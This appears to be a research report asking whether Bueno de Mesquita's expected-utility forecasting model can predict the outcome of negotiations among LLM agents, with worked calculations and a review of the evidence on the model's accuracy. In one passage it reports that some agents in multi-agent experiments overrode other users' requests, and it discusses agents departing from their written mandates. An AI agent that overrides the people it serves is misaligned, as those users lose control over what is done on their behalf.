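# Predicting how AI agents bargain with political expected-utility models

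## What is being predicted, and from what

Since the early 1980s, political scientists have forecast negotiations among governments, ministries, lobbies and firms with models that compute a likely settlement from a few numbers about each party. Software now negotiates too, in the form of LLM agents. An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots, that has a role, a goal and the power to act, in this case by making and answering offers. The question is whether these forecasting models can also predict what LLM agents will agree on.

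Suppose four teams in a company share a computing budget. Each team sends an LLM agent to help settle one number, the percentage of next month's budget that goes to training new AI models. Whatever is left runs the service that customers use. Each agent has a mandate, meaning the goals that its team has assigned to it. An observer reads the four mandates and has to name the final percentage before the agents start talking. The observer's notes might look like this, with how much each agent cares (salience) and how far it could sway the others (influence) on scales from 0 to 100:

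| Agent | Mandate | Position | Salience | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | As much for training as possible | 80 | 90 | 60 |
| Security | 60, to leave room for testing new models | 60 | 40 | 30 |
| Finance | 40, where the fewest machines stand idle | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| Product | No more than 30, to keep the service fast | 20 | 80 | 80 |

The teams are fictional, but their situation is close to real ones. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) built four simulated environments in which different users' agents had to share something, such as a budget or a group food order. They also note that the delivery company DoorDash already has a tool that lets several people's agents fill one cart.

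### The inputs

A multi-party negotiation has at least three parties, so some of them can form a coalition. If the research and finance agents settle on 55 between themselves, the product agent faces a bloc instead of two separate rivals.

The forecast needs a scale on which every possible settlement has a place. When the parties are bargaining over a percentage, the percentage can serve as the scale. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, the New York University political scientist behind the best-known of these models, also makes scales for issues that are not numerical. In a 2009 talk that the Hoover Institution printed, he put Iran's nuclear programme on a scale where 100 stood for civilian nuclear energy and 115 for a research quantity of weapons-grade fuel without a bomb. He estimated that Iran was then above 130, somewhere between having enough fuel for a bomb and building one.

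A party's position is the settlement it openly argues for. Bueno de Mesquita (2011), in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, uses the party's current stated or inferred negotiating position and explicitly excludes its ideal point. The product agent's mandate allows it to accept 30, but the agent argues for 20, so its position is 20. This is easy to get wrong with LLM agents because forecasters can often read their private instructions, which is rarely possible with ministers in a cabinet meeting, and may enter the mandate instead of the opening demand.

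Salience is how willing a party is to give attention and effort to the issue when it comes up. In a talk that appeared as the Carnegie Council's *The Predictioneer's Game* (2009), Bueno de Mesquita told listeners that if the president phoned them, they would walk out to take the call because it was more salient to them than his talk. Influence is how far a party could sway the others if it tried its hardest. The finance agent has an influence of 100 because its team approves the budget, but its salience of 20 means it will probably use little of that influence.

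In real data as well, players with the same influence can differ in salience. *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model* (Scholz, Calbert and Smith) reprints his figures for ten European states that were arguing over when emission standards for medium-sized cars should start. Denmark and Ireland have the same influence, 0.05, but Denmark's salience is 100 and Ireland's is 10. It is less obvious what salience means for a program that answers every message it receives and has nothing else competing for its attention.

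Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for a party. In these models it falls as the settlement moves away from what the party wants, so for the security agent 55 has a higher utility than 45. Expected utility extends this to gambles by multiplying the utility of each possible result by its probability and adding the products. Bueno de Mesquita (2011), in *Applications of Game Theory in Support of Intelligence Analysis*, gives the example of a militant group that values a deal with the government at 100, another attack at 40, and a request for talks that the government ignores or suppresses at 0. If the group thinks the government is as likely to compromise as to suppress, asking for talks is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, which is more than the 40 for attacking, so the group asks. If a public vow never to negotiate lowers the group's estimate of the chance of compromise to 0.3, asking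 is worth 30 and the group attacks, even though its goals haven't changed.

His older forecasting model, which this report calls the expected-utility model, applies that arithmetic to every pair of parties. Each party weighs the gains and risks of challenging each of the others to give way.

Attitude to risk is a party's taste for gambles. Suppose the research agent can have either a certain 60 or an even chance of 80 or 40. Both options average 60, but a risk-averse agent takes the certain 60 and a risk-accepting one takes the gamble. Bueno de Mesquita (1985), in *The War Trap Revisited*, added this to the theory by bending the utility curve. A single number, the risk exponent, sets how far it bends. Forecasters do not ask experts for this number because the model derives it from the other inputs, as Scholz and colleagues explain.

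The last term is the fallback, which is what each party gets if there is no agreement. Suppose last month's figure of 35 percent carries over. If all four agents must consent, and each votes as its mandate implies, 35 is the only possible result, because the product agent loses from any increase and the research agent loses from any cut. Under majority rule, the other three could move the figure to 40 over the product agent's objection. If failing to agree froze the whole budget instead, almost any figure would be better than no agreement.

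*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026) has this structure. Three LLM representatives vote on a plan after one of them, the agenda setter, makes the only final offer. A plan counts as a mutual gain only if all three constituencies do strictly better than under the fallback. Bueno de Mesquita's list of variables for the expected-utility model includes position, salience and potential influence, but has no separate entry for the fallback. A forecaster who relies on the list alone could miss a deadlock that was visible in the mandates.

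### Two meanings of "fitting"

An observer can use a political expected-utility model to forecast a negotiation's outcome from known inputs, or to infer from the observed bargaining which inputs would explain it.

People want forecasts because agents are starting to interact in large numbers and nobody knows much about what happens when they do. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that interactions among agents could outnumber those that involve people before anyone understands what makes interactions among agents go well. In all four environments that Paliskara and colleagues built, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents stalled as teams grew, and some overrode other users' requests. An operator who could predict such results could change the voting rule or the mandates beforehand.

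Anyone with access to the agents can run the budget meeting a hundred times and look at the results, which nobody can do with a treaty conference. Where such rehearsal is possible, the model's forecasts have to be judged against it, a test that forecasts about people never faced. There are still two reasons to use a model. The other agents may belong to other firms, which will not lend out copies for rehearsal. Also, a hundred rehearsals produce a hundred settlements without explaining why they came out as they did.

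Inference is used instead to find out what an agent is pursuing. The agent has a written mandate but may not follow it faithfully. The underlying model may have default preferences, things it tends to favour when nobody has assigned it a goal, and these may affect how it bargains. If the finance agent has instructions to hold out for 40 but keeps drifting towards an even split, something other than its mandate may be influencing it. Bueno de Mesquita makes similar inferences about people. In the Carnegie Council talk, he treats a stated position as a strategic choice from which an analyst can infer how much a party cares about the result and how much about getting credit for a deal.

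Inference is the harder task, because different inputs can produce the same outcome. The simplest serious forecast is the average of the agents' positions, each weighted by influence times salience. An agent with influence 40 and salience 50 has the same weight as one with influence 20 and salience 100, and the experimenter can't tell them apart from any number of settlements without varying one quantity while holding the other fixed.

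An analyst who picks inputs after seeing the result can make nearly any model look good. Bueno de Mesquita likewise distinguishes prediction from "post-diction", noting that a forecaster cannot tailor an argument to results that nobody knows yet.

### Where the approach comes from

The model began as a theory of war. Scholz and colleagues trace its first version to 1980 and to Bueno de Mesquita's 1981 book *The War Trap*, which assumed that foreign-policy leaders try to maximize their expected utility. An early critique of the book, *War and Expected-Utility Theory*, argued that the theory cannot be derived from its stated assumptions, and that the version Bueno de Mesquita tested looks more like a rival theory he claimed to have discredited. A 1985 revision added the risk exponent. In 1986 he and David Lalman changed how the model treats third parties, because under the old formula a country's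 possible scores grew with the number of countries in the system.

By then he was already applying the method to policy and power struggles. In 1984 he published a forecast about Iran after Ayatollah Khomeini, then its Supreme Leader. He wrote that Khamenei and Rafsanjani had the ability to dominate the country's politics, with a slight advantage to Khamenei. Khomeini died in June 1989 and Khamenei succeeded him that month. Rafsanjani became president in August. The forecast was good, and was made five years ahead, but it is a single case that people retell because it came true, and both men were already prominent in 1984, when Khamenei was president and Rafsanjani was speaker of parliament. Audits of many more cases put the model's accuracy at about 90 percent, though Bueno de Mesquita says it is unclear what most of them counted as accurate.

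The model's assumptions reflect its origin in war. Scholz and colleagues call its picture of a decision maker "confrontational and wholly self-interested". Bueno de Mesquita says the model is for negotiation under a threat of coercion, whether between states, inside a government or in business. He does not expect it to work when market forces alone decide the outcome, and he expects it to do less well when the same parties meet repeatedly and trade favours.

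LLM agents fit this description unevenly. An experimenter can tell agents to be self-interested, as in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, where each representative is instructed to maximize its own constituency's payoff. Agents may not comply, though, and that experiment's rules cover the case where a representative votes against its own payoff. Agents have less power to coerce each other than states do, but they can still block a deal, stall, or overwrite another agent's work. Favour-trading could be a bigger problem, because the model handles it badly. The four budget agents might meet every month and make bargains like "you take the machines in March, we take them in April".

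Bueno de Mesquita also assumes that people care about both the outcome and their own standing, so his players drift towards the likely winner even when nobody is pressing them to. An LLM agent has no career to protect, but it may still drift that way, perhaps because its training rewarded agreeable answers. In that case the model would predict the drift correctly, but from a false assumption about motive.

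### What evidence exists

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used the expected-utility model, or a closely related one, to forecast a negotiation among LLM agents and then scored the forecast against what the agents agreed to.

Several studies are closely related, but most use LLM agents to simulate human politics rather than political models to predict AI agents. *Modelling Political Coalition Negotiations Using LLM-based Agents* (2024) had agents represent European parties and compared the results with real coalition agreements. In *Large Language Model Multi Agent Systems*, Arnold, Cross and colleagues simulate European Parliament committees in which agents must turn a draft into a final text through rounds of bargaining and voting. *Digital Pantheon* (2026), which reviews this line of work, criticizes earlier systems for either predicting outcomes without simulating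 the deliberation or simulating the deliberation without tracing its results to anything a reader can verify.

A realistic simulation may not forecast well, either. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, assembled 1,260 AI policies and asked language models to predict, among other things, whom each policy would help or harm. On all three models they compared, a single prompt covering all the stakeholders scored 0.07 to 0.12 higher than separate agents for each stakeholder, on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. Letting the agents revise their answers together changed the scores by at most 0.02. These forecasts were about people, so the results don't show how well anyone can forecast the agents themselves.

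*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tests a different strategic model on LLM agents, in bargaining between only two sides, a buyer and a supplier. The benchmark is a game-theoretic equilibrium, a pattern of play in which neither side could gain by changing its strategy alone. In equilibrium the two sides always reach a deal, after 1.25 rounds on average. The LLM agents reached one 98.9 percent of the time but took 2.98 rounds. Because delay reduced the value of a deal, they kept only 66.2 percent of the available value, compared with 96.4 percent in equilibrium. The theory was nearly right about whether the agents would agree but greatly underestimated how long they would take.

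There is no direct test, but the indirect evidence includes the models' record on human negotiations, which shows how much they add to a simple average when the parties are people. It also includes a growing set of experiments with LLM negotiators. These show how agents actually bargain, but many of them have only two parties, which leaves no coalitions to forecast. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), which reports on a large tournament of negotiating agents, describes two-sided bargaining as well suited to probing what LLMs can do.

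The remaining evidence concerns whether LLMs have stable preferences. Everything in the observer's table assumes they do. If a small change in the wording of the research agent's instructions moves its position from 80 to 55, the table describes the agent under only one prompt, and a forecast based on it may no longer hold after the next edit.

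## Computing a forecast with the expected-utility model

Bueno de Mesquita has never published the code for the expected-utility model. His former firm owns it, and he says his papers and books contain enough of the mathematics for anyone to build something close. In 2011 Scholz and colleagues at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation tried to do so, because they were interested in societies of human and machine agents and wanted to know whether the model could be built into software. They had to piece it together from three decades of publications in which the notation changes, some formulas contradict each other and several steps are missing.

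Their algorithm runs in this order:

1. Put the parties' positions through pairwise votes and find the winner, which is the weighted median.
2. For each pair of parties, compute the utility of a successful challenge, a failed challenge and the status quo, treating everyone as neutral to risk.
3. Compute the probability that the challenger would win, counting the support of third parties.
4. Combine these into the expected utility of challenging.
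5. Derive each party's risk exponent from those expected utilities.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the new exponents.
7. Classify each pair's encounter as conflict, compromise, capitulation or stalemate.
8. Let each party accept one of the offers it has received and move to its new position.
9. Start the next round from the new positions, and stop after a number of rounds that the analyst has chosen.

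The worked example comes from a 1994 chapter by Bueno de Mesquita and covers a dispute among ten European states over car emission standards. Each state's position is the delay it wanted, in years. The last column below shows each state's weight on the issue, which is its influence multiplied by salience.

| State | Influence | Position (years) | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.16 | 4 | 80 | 12.8 |
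| Netherlands | 0.08 | 4 | 80 | 6.4 |
| Denmark | 0.05 | 4 | 100 | 5.0 |
| Luxembourg | 0.03 | 4 | 20 | 0.6 |
| Greece | 0.08 | 7 | 70 | 5.6 |
| Belgium | 0.08 | 7 | 40 | 3.2 |
| Ireland | 0.05 | 7 | 10 | 0.5 |
| UK | 0.16 | 10 | 90 | 14.4 |
| France | 0.16 | 10 | 60 | 9.6 |
| Italy | 0.16 | 10 | 60 | 9.6 |

The states that want four years have a combined weight of 24.8, those that want seven have 9.3, and those that want ten have 33.6. The weighted mean, which needs no further modelling, is (4 × 24.8 + 7 × 9.3 + 10 × 33.6) ÷ 67.7, or 7.39 years.

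### Votes and the weighted median

In the pairwise votes, each party backs whichever of the two positions is closer to its own. Its vote is its weight multiplied by how much closer that position is. In the vote between seven years and ten, the states at four and seven are three years closer to seven, and the states at ten are three years closer to ten. Seven therefore wins by 34.1 to 33.6, leaving out the factor of three common to both sides. Seven also beats four, by 42.9 to 24.8.

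A Condorcet winner is a position that beats every other position in a one-on-one vote. In this kind of model, "voting" covers any use of influence, including threats. *Non-spatial Probabilistic Condorcet Election Methodology* (Wise and Bankes, 2015) explains why a forecaster would expect bargaining to end at the Condorcet winner. As long as the parties are free to make proposals, somebody has a motive to propose it, and once proposed it cannot be defeated, even if it pleases no one.

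A Condorcet winner does not always exist, but there is one when the options lie along one line and each party likes an outcome less the further it is from that party's own position. The winner is then the weighted median, the position with half of the total weight on either side. Here the weighted median is 7 years.

A small change in one input can reverse that result. If an expert puts Greece's salience at 60 instead of 70, Greece's weight falls from 5.6 to 4.8, position 7 loses to position 10 by 33.3 to 33.6, and the weighted median moves to 10. The weighted mean barely changes, from 7.390 to 7.395. Experts who score salience from 0 to 100 could easily differ by ten points, so an ordinary disagreement about one country can move the median across half the scale.

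To handle uncertain inputs, Bueno de Mesquita runs the model many times with randomly varied inputs and reports the range that contains 95 percent of the results. Wise and Bankes instead change the vote. They argue that either of two almost equally strong coalitions could prevail, so a slight shift in the balance should change the odds only slightly. In their simplest formula, a side's chance of winning is its strength divided by the combined strength of both sides. Applied to the ten states, the formula gives seven years a 0.504 chance of beating ten years when Greece's salience is 70, and a 0.498 chance when it is 60. The forecaster no longer gets a single clear answer, but a contest this close doesn't justify one.

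### One pair of states

The next step is to compute the challenges between pairs of states, such as Germany and the UK. Germany wants four years and the UK wants ten, so no two states in the table are further apart.

The utilities depend on the distance between the two positions as a fraction of the whole range, written d, and on the challenger's risk exponent, written r:

Success = 2 − 4 × (0.5 − 0.5d)^r

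Failure = 2 − 4 × (0.5 + 0.5d)^r

Status quo = 2 − 4 × 0.5^r

Success means that the rival adopts the challenger's position, and failure means that the challenger adopts the rival's. For Germany and the UK, d is 1. On the first pass r is also 1, which makes a party neutral to risk. Success is then worth 2, failure −2 and the status quo 0. The 2s and 4s in the formulas have no political meaning. Bueno de Mesquita added them because the exponent can be a fraction, and a negative number raised to a fractional power may not be a real number.

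The probability of winning comes from the same votes as before. Third parties back the side whose position they prefer, in proportion to their weight and to how much they prefer it. The Netherlands, Denmark and Luxembourg back Germany, and France and Italy back the UK. Greece, Belgium and Ireland are equally far from both and add nothing to either side. Germany's chance is therefore 24.8 ÷ (24.8 + 33.6), or 0.425. With no allies on either side it would be 12.8 ÷ 27.2, about 0.47, so the coalitions slightly lower Germany's chance.

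The UK might also give way without a fight. The model uses the rival's salience, as a fraction, for the chance that it resists. The value of challenging is

s × [P × Success + (1 − P) × Failure] + (1 − s) × Success

where s is the rival's salience and P is the challenger's chance of winning. For Germany this comes to 0.9 × (0.425 × 2 − 0.575 × 2) + 0.1 × 2 = −0.07. For the UK it is 0.8 × (0.575 × 2 − 0.425 × 2) + 0.2 × 2 = 0.64. The UK does better partly because its coalition is stronger and partly because Germany's salience is lower, so Germany is a little more likely to fold.

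The model then subtracts the value of leaving the rival alone. If Germany does nothing, the UK may stay where it is, with probability Q, or move of its own accord. Bueno de Mesquita assumes that players drift towards the median when nobody is pressing them. Germany is on the far side of the median from the UK, so this drift would bring the UK closer to what Germany wants, and Germany would give up nothing. If the UK were between Germany and the median, the drift would take it further from Germany.

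With Q set to 1, nobody moves unless challenged, and the value of waiting is the value of the status quo. This value is 0 for a risk-neutral party, so the net expected utilities remain −0.07 for Germany and 0.64 for the UK.

### Who moves, and how far

The signs of those two numbers determine what kind of encounter the pair will have. If both are positive, each side thinks it has the advantage and there is a conflict. If both are negative, neither challenges the other and there is a stalemate. If one is positive and the other negative, the party with the positive number has the advantage and the other moves toward its position. The weaker party moves part of the way (a compromise) if its expected loss is smaller than the stronger party's expected gain, and all the way (a capitulation) if its expected loss is larger.

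Germany and the UK are in a compromise. Following a sentence in the 1994 chapter, Scholz and colleagues calculate the size of the concession by multiplying the distance between the parties by the ratio of the weaker side's expected utility to the stronger side's, ignoring signs. The ratio is 0.07 ÷ 0.64, or 0.11, and the distance is six years. Germany concedes 0.67 years and moves from 4 to 4.67.

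Oddly, the concession shrinks as the stronger side's expected gain grows, because that gain is the denominator. Luxembourg has the same position as Germany but a salience of only 20, so the UK expects much more from challenging it, 1.66 instead of 0.64. Luxembourg's own expected utility is the same as Germany's, −0.07. By the formula, Luxembourg concedes only 0.26 years, less than half as much as Germany, even though it cares far less about car emissions. Bueno de Mesquita describes the result as a weighted average of what the two sides can enforce, which would suggest the opposite. Scholz and colleagues present their equation as a literal reading of an unclear passage, and they may have read it correctly.

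A party can receive several offers in a round. Bueno de Mesquita writes that players choose the best offer made to them, that stronger players can enforce their proposals, and that a player moves as little as it can when proposals are equally enforceable. The reconstruction turns this into an order of preference for equally enforceable offers. When offers are not equally enforceable, it suggests that the party might yield to the challenger with the highest expected utility. These two rules can move the same party to different positions, and the published descriptions do not specify how to combine them.

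### The risk exponent

No state has moved yet, because the algorithm uses the first pass only to estimate each party's attitude to risk. It calculates the risk exponent from how exposed each party's position is, not from gambles offered to the governments or their behavior in other disputes.

Bueno de Mesquita argued in 1985 that a state has chosen a safe policy and must dislike risk if its rivals would gain little by challenging it, and that it has chosen a dangerous policy and must be willing to take risks if they would gain a lot. The model therefore adds up what all the other parties would expect to gain by challenging a given party. With Q at 1, the totals for the ten parties range from 0.04 for the UK to 7.54 for Luxembourg, with Germany at 3.16.

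Two formulas turn the totals into exponents. The first rescales them so that they run from −1 to 1:

R = (2 × own total − highest total − lowest total) ÷ (highest total − lowest total)

The second converts R into the exponent:

r = (1 − R/3) ÷ (1 + R/3)

The UK has an R of −1 and an exponent of 2, the most cautious values possible. Luxembourg has an R of 1 and an exponent of 0.5, the most daring values possible. Germany is close to neutral, with an R of −0.17 and an exponent of 1.12. Scholz and colleagues could find no reason for the divisor of 3 except that it keeps the exponent between 0.5 and 2.

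The exponent matters a lot. The table below shows the encounter between Germany and the UK recalculated with Q set to 1 and the same exponent for both countries, with everything else unchanged.

| Exponent for both | Value of the status quo | Germany's expected utility | UK's expected utility | Encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.83 | 0.76 | 1.47 | Conflict, UK favoured |
| 1 | 0 | −0.07 | 0.64 | Compromise, Germany concedes 0.67 years |
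| 2 | 1 | −1.07 | −0.36 | Stalemate |

For two parties at opposite ends of the scale, the exponent changes only the value of the status quo, while success stays at 2 and failure at −2. A cautious party values the status quo at 1 and sees little reason to fight. A risk-accepting party values it at −0.83 and would rather risk a fight. In the conflict in the top row, the reconstruction moves the side with the lower expected utility to the other's position, so Germany would give up all six years. Bueno de Mesquita says only that such a conflict has an uncertain outcome. In the bottom row, Germany gives up nothing.

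With the derived exponents, 1.12 for Germany and 2 for the UK, the second pass gives −0.23 and −0.36. The outcome changes from a compromise to a stalemate, and Germany stays at 4.

The two governments may perceive their encounter differently. The model computes four expected utilities for each pair because each side estimates both its own and its rival's, applying its own exponent to both. Germany, with an exponent of 1.12, would think that the UK has the upper hand and would expect to make a concession. The UK, with an exponent of 2, would expect a stalemate. The reconstruction classifies the encounter by combining each side's estimate of its own expected utility.

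Luxembourg's case shows how far the exponent can override the other inputs. On the first pass, Luxembourg was the weaker party against the UK. On the second, its expected utility is 0.76 and the UK's is 0.66, so the two are in conflict and the model favours Luxembourg to win, even though it has the least influence of the ten and a salience of 20. Luxembourg's prospects in a fight are the same on both passes, and the forecast changed because the model now treats Luxembourg as risk-seeking and the UK as risk-averse.

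Luxembourg's position does not explain that description, since Germany and Denmark hold the same position and the formulas give the three exponents of 0.5, 1.12 and 1.45. The difference can only come from their salience. Others expect to gain by challenging a party with low salience, because it is likely to give in. The model scores this exposure as a love of risk, even when the party simply cares little about the issue. The original 1985 equations for expected utility did not include salience, which was added in the 1986 revision, so this may be an accidental result of combining two versions of the model.

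The budget meeting has the same problem. The finance agent comes out as the most exposed of the four agents and gets an exponent of 0.5 because its salience is 20, even though its position of 40 is the weighted median, which is the safest position by the model's own logic. The product agent, with a position at the bottom of the scale and a salience of 80, gets an exponent of 2. The exponents would be the same if all four agents were copies of one LLM with identical attitudes to risk, because the calculation doesn't use any information about the agents' behaviour.

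The method itself produces part of the spread. The reconstruction takes the highest and lowest totals from the parties in the dispute, so unless all the totals are equal, one party must get 0.5 and another must get 2, however similar the parties are. In his 1985 procedure, Bueno de Mesquita instead compared each nation's actual alliances with the best and worst sets of alliances it could have had.

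Even in its original form, the inference is doubtful. In *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory*, O'Neill (1998) points out that a state's policy may score as safe on the 1985 measure only because the political forces happen to be arranged that way, and that the state may have wanted the policy for other reasons. If the measure then correlates with something else, such as success in war, the correlation is real but can't be interpreted as an effect of risk attitude. O'Neill also objects more broadly that scholars attribute risk attitudes where there is no scale on which to define them. He accepts that models with a policy scale, like this one, can define risk attitude properly, but that doesn't make exposure good evidence of it.

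There was some justification for deriving the exponent for governments, because few heads of state would agree to choose between a series of hypothetical lotteries. An experimenter can ask an LLM agent to make these choices, so there is less reason to guess its exponent.

### The forecasts and the outcome

Bueno de Mesquita's 1994 chapter gives two forecasts for the emissions dispute. The dominant outcome is a delay of 8.35 years. If the parties are willing to negotiate a little longer, the forecast rises to 9.05 years and stays there. The states settled on 8.83 years.

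| Method | Forecast (years) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted median of opening positions | 7 | −1.83 |
| Weighted mean of opening positions | 7.39 | −1.44 |
| Published model, first forecast | 8.35 | −0.48 |
| Published model, longer negotiation | 9.05 | +0.22 |
| Reconstruction, after round 1 | 8.4 | −0.43 |
| Reconstruction, after rounds 2 to 5 | 9.9 | +1.07 |

The published model clearly improves on both simple averages for this dispute. Its rounds of bargaining move the result from the middle of the scale towards the heavier camp's position of ten years, and the real settlement also lay in that direction. But the case is weak evidence that the model is accurate, because it covers only one issue, the forecasts and the outcome appeared in the same chapter, and it is easier to produce two forecasts on either side of the outcome than one that matches it.

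The reconstruction starts at 8.4, close to the published 8.35, but then rises to 9.9, whereas the original settled at 9.05. The median then falls from 9.9 to 7.4 in round six, before rising to 8.8 in round seven and 9.6 in round eight. Scholz and colleagues write that the results generally do not stabilize, and that nothing in the algorithm gives a reason to expect them to.

The forecast therefore depends heavily on when the analyst stops. An analyst who already knew the answer could stop after round seven, report 8.8 and claim to be within two weeks of the truth. Stopping one round earlier would put the forecast off by more than a year. The weighted mean of the moving positions is much steadier, staying between 7.3 and 7.6 through all eight rounds, and Scholz and colleagues were surprised that Bueno de Mesquita kept using the median. In this dispute, however, the mean is more than a year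 too low in every round.

### Problems with the reconstruction

Scholz and colleagues checked their reconstruction against graphs in the 1994 chapter that plot one state's expected utilities against those of the others. They looked at whether each state fell in the same quadrant, meaning that both expected utilities had the same sign as in the original. Every state did in the graphs for Belgium and France. They estimated the probability of matching one graph by chance at about four in a million.

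This calculation overstates how demanding the test was. It counts nine states per graph, but in each case two of them share the focal state's position, so their expected utilities are zero and the original graphs leave them out. States in the same camp also tend to land near each other, so the matches aren't independent. Finally, a quadrant shows only the signs of the expected utilities, while the size of a concession depends on their magnitudes, which nobody could check because the original graphs show names without exact points.

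The third graph, for the Netherlands, matched only when the authors computed the view from Luxembourg instead. They concluded that the published figure was wrong. That is plausible, but they decided themselves whether the error was in the published figure or in their own computation.

Scholz and colleagues had the most difficulty with Q, the chance that a rival left alone will stay where it is. Bueno de Mesquita used 1 in 1985 and 0.5 in 1986, and in 2011 he gave 0.5 as the default when there is no independent measure. The 1994 chapter does not mention a value. Scholz and colleagues needed 1 to reproduce its graphs, and when they tried 0.5, Greece and Belgium moved to different quadrants in the Netherlands example. A lower Q makes waiting more attractive if the rival is likely to move in a helpful direction, and less attractive if it is likely to move away. An arbitrary choice of Q can therefore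 change the sign of an expected utility, and with it the type of encounter.

They also tried the worked example in *A decision making model* (Bueno de Mesquita, 1997), a dispute known as the "Sultan" problem. With Q at either value, the results were very different from the published ones. The 1997 article was supposed to describe the same model as the 1994 chapter and had looked like the clearest guide to it. But the article reverses the subscripts in the risk formula, which makes a party's risk attitude depend on what it expects to gain by challenging others instead of what they expect to gain by challenging it. It also gives a conversion formula that does not fit the exponent's intended range. The abstract's statement that the model gives up some theoretical purity for practical use hardly explains why outsiders can't reproduce the worked example.

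There are at least three possible explanations for the failure. The reconstruction may have a step wrong that made little difference to the emissions data. The commercial program may contain steps that Bueno de Mesquita never published. Or the published example may contain errors, as the graph for the Netherlands seems to. Nobody without access to the program's code can tell which explanation is right.

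Scholz and colleagues concluded that it would be premature to build software agents on the model. Using it to forecast what agents will do is less demanding, since the agents need not reason in the way it describes. But the forecaster still needs one definite algorithm, and "the expected-utility model" currently refers to a family of them. Anyone who tests it on LLM agents would therefore have to fix the value of Q, the rule for choosing among offers and the number of rounds before seeing any results. Bueno de Mesquita also achieved his forecasting record with his own program, and a reconstruction would not necessarily match it.

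### Open versions

Bueno de Mesquita has since replaced the model with a more complicated game, while other researchers have written open versions of the old one. The software index Ecosyste.ms lists a 2014 Python project by David Masad that attempts to replicate the reconstruction. *Agents in Conflict*, Masad's 2016 dissertation at George Mason University, has public code that implements the expected-utility model with several extensions. Not all of the code runs as it stands, and some of the data files are missing.

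Masad ran the variants on historical data about conflicts between states and compared their results with what happened. A version with a different account of coercion, inspired by the strategist Thomas Schelling, explained more than the original model. So the original model's rules for who gives way to whom may not be the best available, even in the field it was designed for.

A larger project is *KTAB*, an open-source C++ toolkit from KAPSARC, an energy research centre in Saudi Arabia. It is designed for modelling bargaining among roughly 5 to 50 groups. One of its example programs adjusts a model's parameters until the output closely matches a known result. An experimenter trying to infer an agent's inputs from its behaviour would need something similar.

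*Analyzing Coalitions in China's Policy Formulation* (2016) uses the toolkit to predict whether China would open its oil and gas sector to private companies, and finds that little reform is likely. It describes its model as similar to the one from 1997 and cites others' trouble replicating that model as a reason for publishing everything. The main steps resemble those of the earlier model. Parties assess each other's appetite for risk, pick a target, make a proposal and settle on a new position, and they repeat this for ten turns.

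The newer model, however, changes several of the details that caused trouble in the reconstruction. Each side in a contest has a probability of winning, instead of one side winning for certain. Parties assume that others' attitudes to risk are somewhat like their own, but adjust halfway towards the true ones, whereas in the older model they appear not to adjust at all. Attitudes range from strongly risk-averse, for the party whose position is most likely to be adopted, to neutral, for the one whose position is least likely. No party is risk-seeking, so Luxembourg could not be either, but its attitude to risk would still come from its position's chances and not from anything it had done.

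The toolkit also calculates each party's fallback, its best alternative to an agreement, as the expected value of an open contest with its rival, given the coalitions on each side. This suits governments that can put pressure on each other. In the budget meeting, however, failure to agree carries over last month's 35 percent, so the fallback is a known number that doesn't depend on who would win a contest. An experimenter would have to change the code to enter that number.

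## Choosing rival models and a standard of accuracy

The emissions dispute is a single case, but judging a model's accuracy takes many negotiations, a clear rule for when a forecast counts as right, and rival methods applied to the same questions. Political scientists have debated these requirements since the 1990s, and their debate shows what a forecast of LLM bargaining would have to beat.

### The CIA record

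Much of the expected-utility model's reputation comes from Stanley Feder, a political analyst in American intelligence for twenty years, who evaluated the model's use at the CIA. Experts on a country or issue supplied the inputs, and the program computed the outcome. According to Bueno de Mesquita, Feder found the model accurate about 90 percent of the time across more than 1,700 cases.

According to Bueno de Mesquita, the forecasting researcher Kesten Green objected in *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002) that the analysts who supplied the model's inputs were also right about 90 percent of the time. If so, an agency that already employs the analysts would gain nothing from the model.

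Bueno de Mesquita replied that Green had left out half of the finding. Feder counted a forecast as "on target" if it was close to the outcome, and as a bull's-eye if it was exactly right. The model and the analysts were both on target 90 percent of the time, but the model hit the bull's-eye about 60 percent of the time, twice as often as the analysts. When the two disagreed, the model was right.

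The reply answers Green, but the figures are still hard to use. If the model's forecast was right every time it differed from the analysts', the model should have been on target more often than they were, unless the forecasts differed only in details within the target or the figures come from different sets of cases. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how wide the target was, which Bueno de Mesquita himself finds unclear. In the budget meeting, a forecaster who always predicts 50 and counts any miss of up to 20 points as correct would be "right" about every settlement from 30 to 70.

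The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has studied the forecasts of political experts, asked how hard the models' questions were, since a weather forecaster can easily score 90 percent by predicting no rain in Phoenix. Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Judging Judgment*, answered with a list of eighteen questions the models had addressed, including who would succeed Khomeini, whether the Italian government could fall over wage indexing and whether the coup in the Soviet Union would succeed. Few of the answers were obvious at the time, but eighteen examples don't show how hard the other cases were. Several are also yes-or-no questions, which random guessing would get right half the time.

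Tetlock also suggested that the model might do no more than averaging does, which Bueno de Mesquita called the telling challenge. Feder's comparison doesn't answer it, because it tested the model against the analysts' own forecasts and not against the weighted mean of the numbers they entered into the model.

In the same article, Bueno de Mesquita tested his newer model against an even simpler rival, a forecast of no change. He entered data from 1980 for about 100 countries and forecast how democratic each would be in every year from 1981 to 2008. The no-change forecast was more accurate in the 1980s, and the model was more accurate after 1990. However, many countries became more democratic when the Cold War ended, so any method that predicted some movement in that direction would have become more accurate than the no-change forecast. He also derived one of the inputs from a theory that he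 and a colleague published in 2009, after the changes had happened. Still, a test on LLM agents should include the same baseline. For the budget meeting, the no-change forecast is last month's 35 percent, the weighted median is 40 and the weighted mean is 47.5.

### Role-play as a rival

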